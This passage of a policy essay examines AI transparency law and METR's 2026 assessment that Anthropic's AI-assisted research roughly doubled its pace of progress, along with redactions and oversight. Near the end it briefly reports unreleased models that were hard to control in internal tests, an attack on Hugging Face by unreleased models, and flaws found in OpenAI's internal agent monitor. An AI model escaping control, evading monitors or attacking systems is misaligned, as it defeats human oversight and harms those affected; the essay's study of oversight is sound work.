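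But even a vague promise is public, so rivals, journalists and customers can compare it with better ones. People could notice that OpenAI's risk tiers were missing only because the company had committed to them. For a regulator trying to learn about capabilities, the EU's demand for test results and samples is a better answer to the critics, because a company can't meet it with general statements.

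Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle to disclosing forecasts. A developer's estimate of when its models will reach a new level of hacking skill could be very valuable to a competitor or an investor. Both laws allow for this. SB 53 lets companies black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, provided they describe and justify the omissions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the full documents, must keep them confidential, and accepts that statements about future plans may change.

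The Code lets developers redact a Model Report if the national security laws that apply to them require it. Most of the leading signatories are American. If the US government used a legal order to back a request like the one it made in September about AISI, European officials might receive a report with the most important pages missing.

Small firms face less legal risk in California than in Europe, because SB 53's fines apply only to developers above the revenue limit. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours free markets, praises the law for requiring disclosure and incident reports without making companies seek approval before a release. But the law requires very little of a small company with a dangerous model. The legislature acknowledged this in the text of the law, which says that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic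 risks in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

The EU's threshold depends on compute alone, and computing power keeps getting cheaper. The Code's drafters assumed that only about five to 15 companies would fall under its safety chapter. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add a test of capabilities. The Code lets small and medium-sized firms write simpler reports. But unless the threshold rises, the few reports on the most advanced models could get lost among reports on ordinary ones.

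Governments also need staff to read these disclosures. The drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team working on the Act to 200. They pointed out that Britain's AISI had hired world-class experts, although it had no regulation to enforce, by paying more, recruiting faster and headhunting. California's reports go to an agency better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, although it has since hired one of the Carnegie report's writers.

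The drafters' most specific complaint was that urgent deadlines kept the AI Office's staff so busy that following the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job". They proposed a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on advanced models. The unit could start with the companies' own forecasts. If five to 15 developers each made one estimate for each of four main dangers, there would be 20 to 60 estimates. Two or three people could compare these with each other and with what the next models turn out to do.

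## Anthropic and METR: measuring progress that happens inside the company

California's requirement for quarterly summaries of internal risk is one of the few legal requirements that cover models a company uses internally but has not released. These models matter more now that developers use their strongest ones to help build the next. In November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic's statements about this changed several times that autumn.

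### How internal use widens the gap

While a company's staff use a new model, everyone else has to judge progress from older and weaker ones. If the new model also speeds up research, the same delay hides more progress. Suppose a company always releases a model four months after its staff start using it. If the pace of research doubles, the public is behind by as much progress as used to take eight months, even though the company is no more secretive than before. Hospitals and banks still need as long as before to install fixes.

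Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Released models gave little sign that this was changing the pace of progress. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a think tank) pointed out that Epoch AI's independent tests still showed no recent speed-up in August. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued as before. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

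Even specialists had expected less. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

### What METR saw

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also gave METR figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, along with test scores for unreleased models, its own studies of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

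METR called this access unprecedented, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore depended heavily on Anthropic's own measurements. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

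METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### How METR arrived at "twice as fast"

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR calculated the acceleration by dividing the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 by the earlier rate. For example, if scores had risen by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would be 1.9.

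| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The overall judgement compares Anthropic's current pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and draws on evidence METR could not publish. The uncertainty is large, but even the low end of the main interval would mean that Anthropic had made as much progress in a year as it would have made in eighteen months at its old pace.

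METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress. In the invented example, a true earlier rate of 13 points a year would make the acceleration about 1.5. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make the comparison with Anthropic's own earlier models fairer.

All these figures concern well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR is uncertain how closely progress on these tasks tracks progress on messier work. Anthropic's tests are also increasingly saturated, and the pace of progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

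### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. METR guessed that AI help accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate without this help, instead of twice the old rate.

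The acceleration may have begun for reasons other than AI. METR thinks such factors probably played a part in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's earlier statement that its human researchers were responsible for the advances behind Mythos Preview. In this argument, AI keeps the faster pace going. Outsiders can't check this part because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon, and METR found no shortage of compute or data holding progress back.

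To double a company's overall progress, AI has to speed up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that progress comes from both more training compute and better methods. Suppose progress used to be one unit a year, with half coming from each. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to supply all the extra progress, so their contribution must triple from half a unit a year to one and a half. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

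Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their labour and this experimental compute matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute doesn't change, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12-fold.

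This agreement is weaker support than it looks. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised its staff survey for its small sample and framing, and because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Cotra's equal weighting is also only an assumption. If labour counted for two thirds, it would have to increase by a factor of only about 3 to 5, before any allowance for harder ideas.

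But if Cotra is even roughly right, researchers have to become several times faster before benchmark scores rise twice as fast. A reliable measure of research speed inside a company could therefore show the speedup earlier than the scores would.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it cut confidential material "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

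The company's reason is plausible. A rival that learned which training methods had worked could copy them, which would speed up the race that Amodei wants to slow. But outsiders can't judge whether each cut was necessary, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain how to combine it.

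### The August risk report

METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version. In the public report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

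METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic could have written this without revealing anything about its methods.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

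### A threshold that depends on a forecast

That threshold, in Anthropic's policy in force since 8 July, concerns automated research. A model would meet it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if the pace of progress doubled, so that Anthropic made two years' progress at the old rate in one year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. The policy applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling, so the company does not have to wait until it happens.

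Anthropic's public position changed quickly as it prepared to sell shares:

| Date in 2026 | Where | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Share prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
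| 10 November | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold |

Anthropic said on 10 November that it based this decision on its overall pace of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on observations of its current ones. This is compatible with the system card from the day before, which covered only one model.

It makes sense to count expectations because benchmarks can reveal a faster pace only after several new models exist, and by then the research behind those models is finished. Suppose a company's pace doubles on 1 January and it needs six months of new models to be sure. If it waits for that evidence, it will act on 1 July, after making as much progress as it used to make in a year. If it had forecast the doubling in October, it could have had safeguards ready by 1 January.

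A threshold like this makes forecasting part of the safety policy. Anthropic has to estimate how strong the next models will be and how much they will speed up research, then decide whether the estimate justifies action. "Expect" could mean a 90% chance or a 51% chance. A company that acts on a lower probability gets more warning but also more false alarms.

The forecast Anthropic published is of little use to outsiders because, as Zinner points out, the company did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. If Anthropic's pace of progress turns out to be 1.6 times the old rate in late 2027, nobody outside the company will know whether the forecast was wrong. A statement such as "a 70% chance of at least twice the old rate by June 2027" would be easy to check later and would not reveal any training methods.

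The forecast may also have come late. Four days earlier, Cotra had concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. METR considered it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed it, in which case the company's announcement came 118 days later.

The decision does not require Anthropic to stop its research. The company plans to record critical AI-development activity and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It also plans more security research and more systematic tests of how its models behave. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but won't commit to following them if other companies don't. Zinner found no announcement of the decision outside the share documents, so an official who followed only the company's news page could have missed it.

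### Unreleased models that shocked researchers

Two weeks later, Axios reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had made public. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and that rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made the models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some people wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

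OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. It added that it might slow down or hold models back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work.

The sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no earlier forecast that would show how wrong the researchers had been. But there are so many sources that the story is unlikely to reflect just a few unhappy employees, and some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

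If companies never released their best models, the public would be safer from misuse by customers, but officials would lose their main opportunities to learn about the models. They would have no launch to prompt a system card and no planned release to start the American access period. IFP also warns that a growing gap between internal and public models could give a company great economic power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion.

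### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside assessors depend on employees who can speak to them frankly. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about such conversations. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published its report in late August. The three had been involved in the investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

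OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said its investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company insisted the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI did not publicly explain what the researchers had disclosed.

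Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the three wrote in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

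Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the rules. A company can reasonably punish an employee who gives away secrets, even to a trusted assessor. But if staff don't know what they may tell an assessor, the careful ones will say less in interviews like the 15 that METR held at Anthropic. California's whistleblower protections probably wouldn't help, because they cover reports to public authorities and internal channels, and METR is a private nonprofit. Companies could reduce the problem by agreeing on written rules with the assessor beforehand and letting staff check doubtful cases without risking their jobs.

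### Getting a view inside earlier

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. IFP examined their case and found good evidence that AI research is becoming more automated, but much less evidence about how far this will accelerate progress. It therefore looked for measures that would have few downsides if the danger proved small. IFP made 23 recommendations, including that companies publish information about trends and risks in automated research and that Congress pass a law requiring transparency.

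The share of code that AI writes is already a poor measure of progress, because it was a large majority in August and can't rise much further. It would be more useful for companies to publish their best internal model's score on a common index, the date when staff began using it, and the estimated pace of progress with a range. OpenAI published its loss record, which shows that a company can release a figure of this kind without describing its methods. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to disclose the exact staff survey question and how long people spent answering it, and to publish precisely defined estimates from the company and its leading researchers.

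Companies would still choose what to measure, and the August report shows how little a rounded public statement can reveal. IFP also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its present budget, and to let it advise senior officials directly. With enough experts, CAISI could examine the evidence that companies won't publish. Anthropic says it redacted material that could help other developers. That is a reason to keep the material out of a public report, but a weak reason to withhold it from a small group of officials with good security.

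Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A subpoena would be quicker than building up an agency, but it would give Congress only a single snapshot of one company. If the pace of progress has doubled, that snapshot would go out of date twice as fast. Regular private reports to CAISI would be better for following a trend.

Outside assessors can start sooner. Amodei and Sam Altman both support giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to Chan and Huamani. There is some precedent in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the dangers from AI agents that developers use internally. The companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. They may find it harder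 to be open about how they make better models, which is what METR needed to know in the autumn, than about how they supervise their agents.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

Two terms of METR's work at Anthropic need changing. The company could drop part of the study while it was under way, and it could decide alone what to redact. An agreement could fix the scope in advance, require the company to send the complete report to CAISI, and let an independent referee settle disputes over the public version. Every leading developer would need to accept similar terms, because otherwise the most open company would face the most criticism, and others could avoid it by staying secretive.
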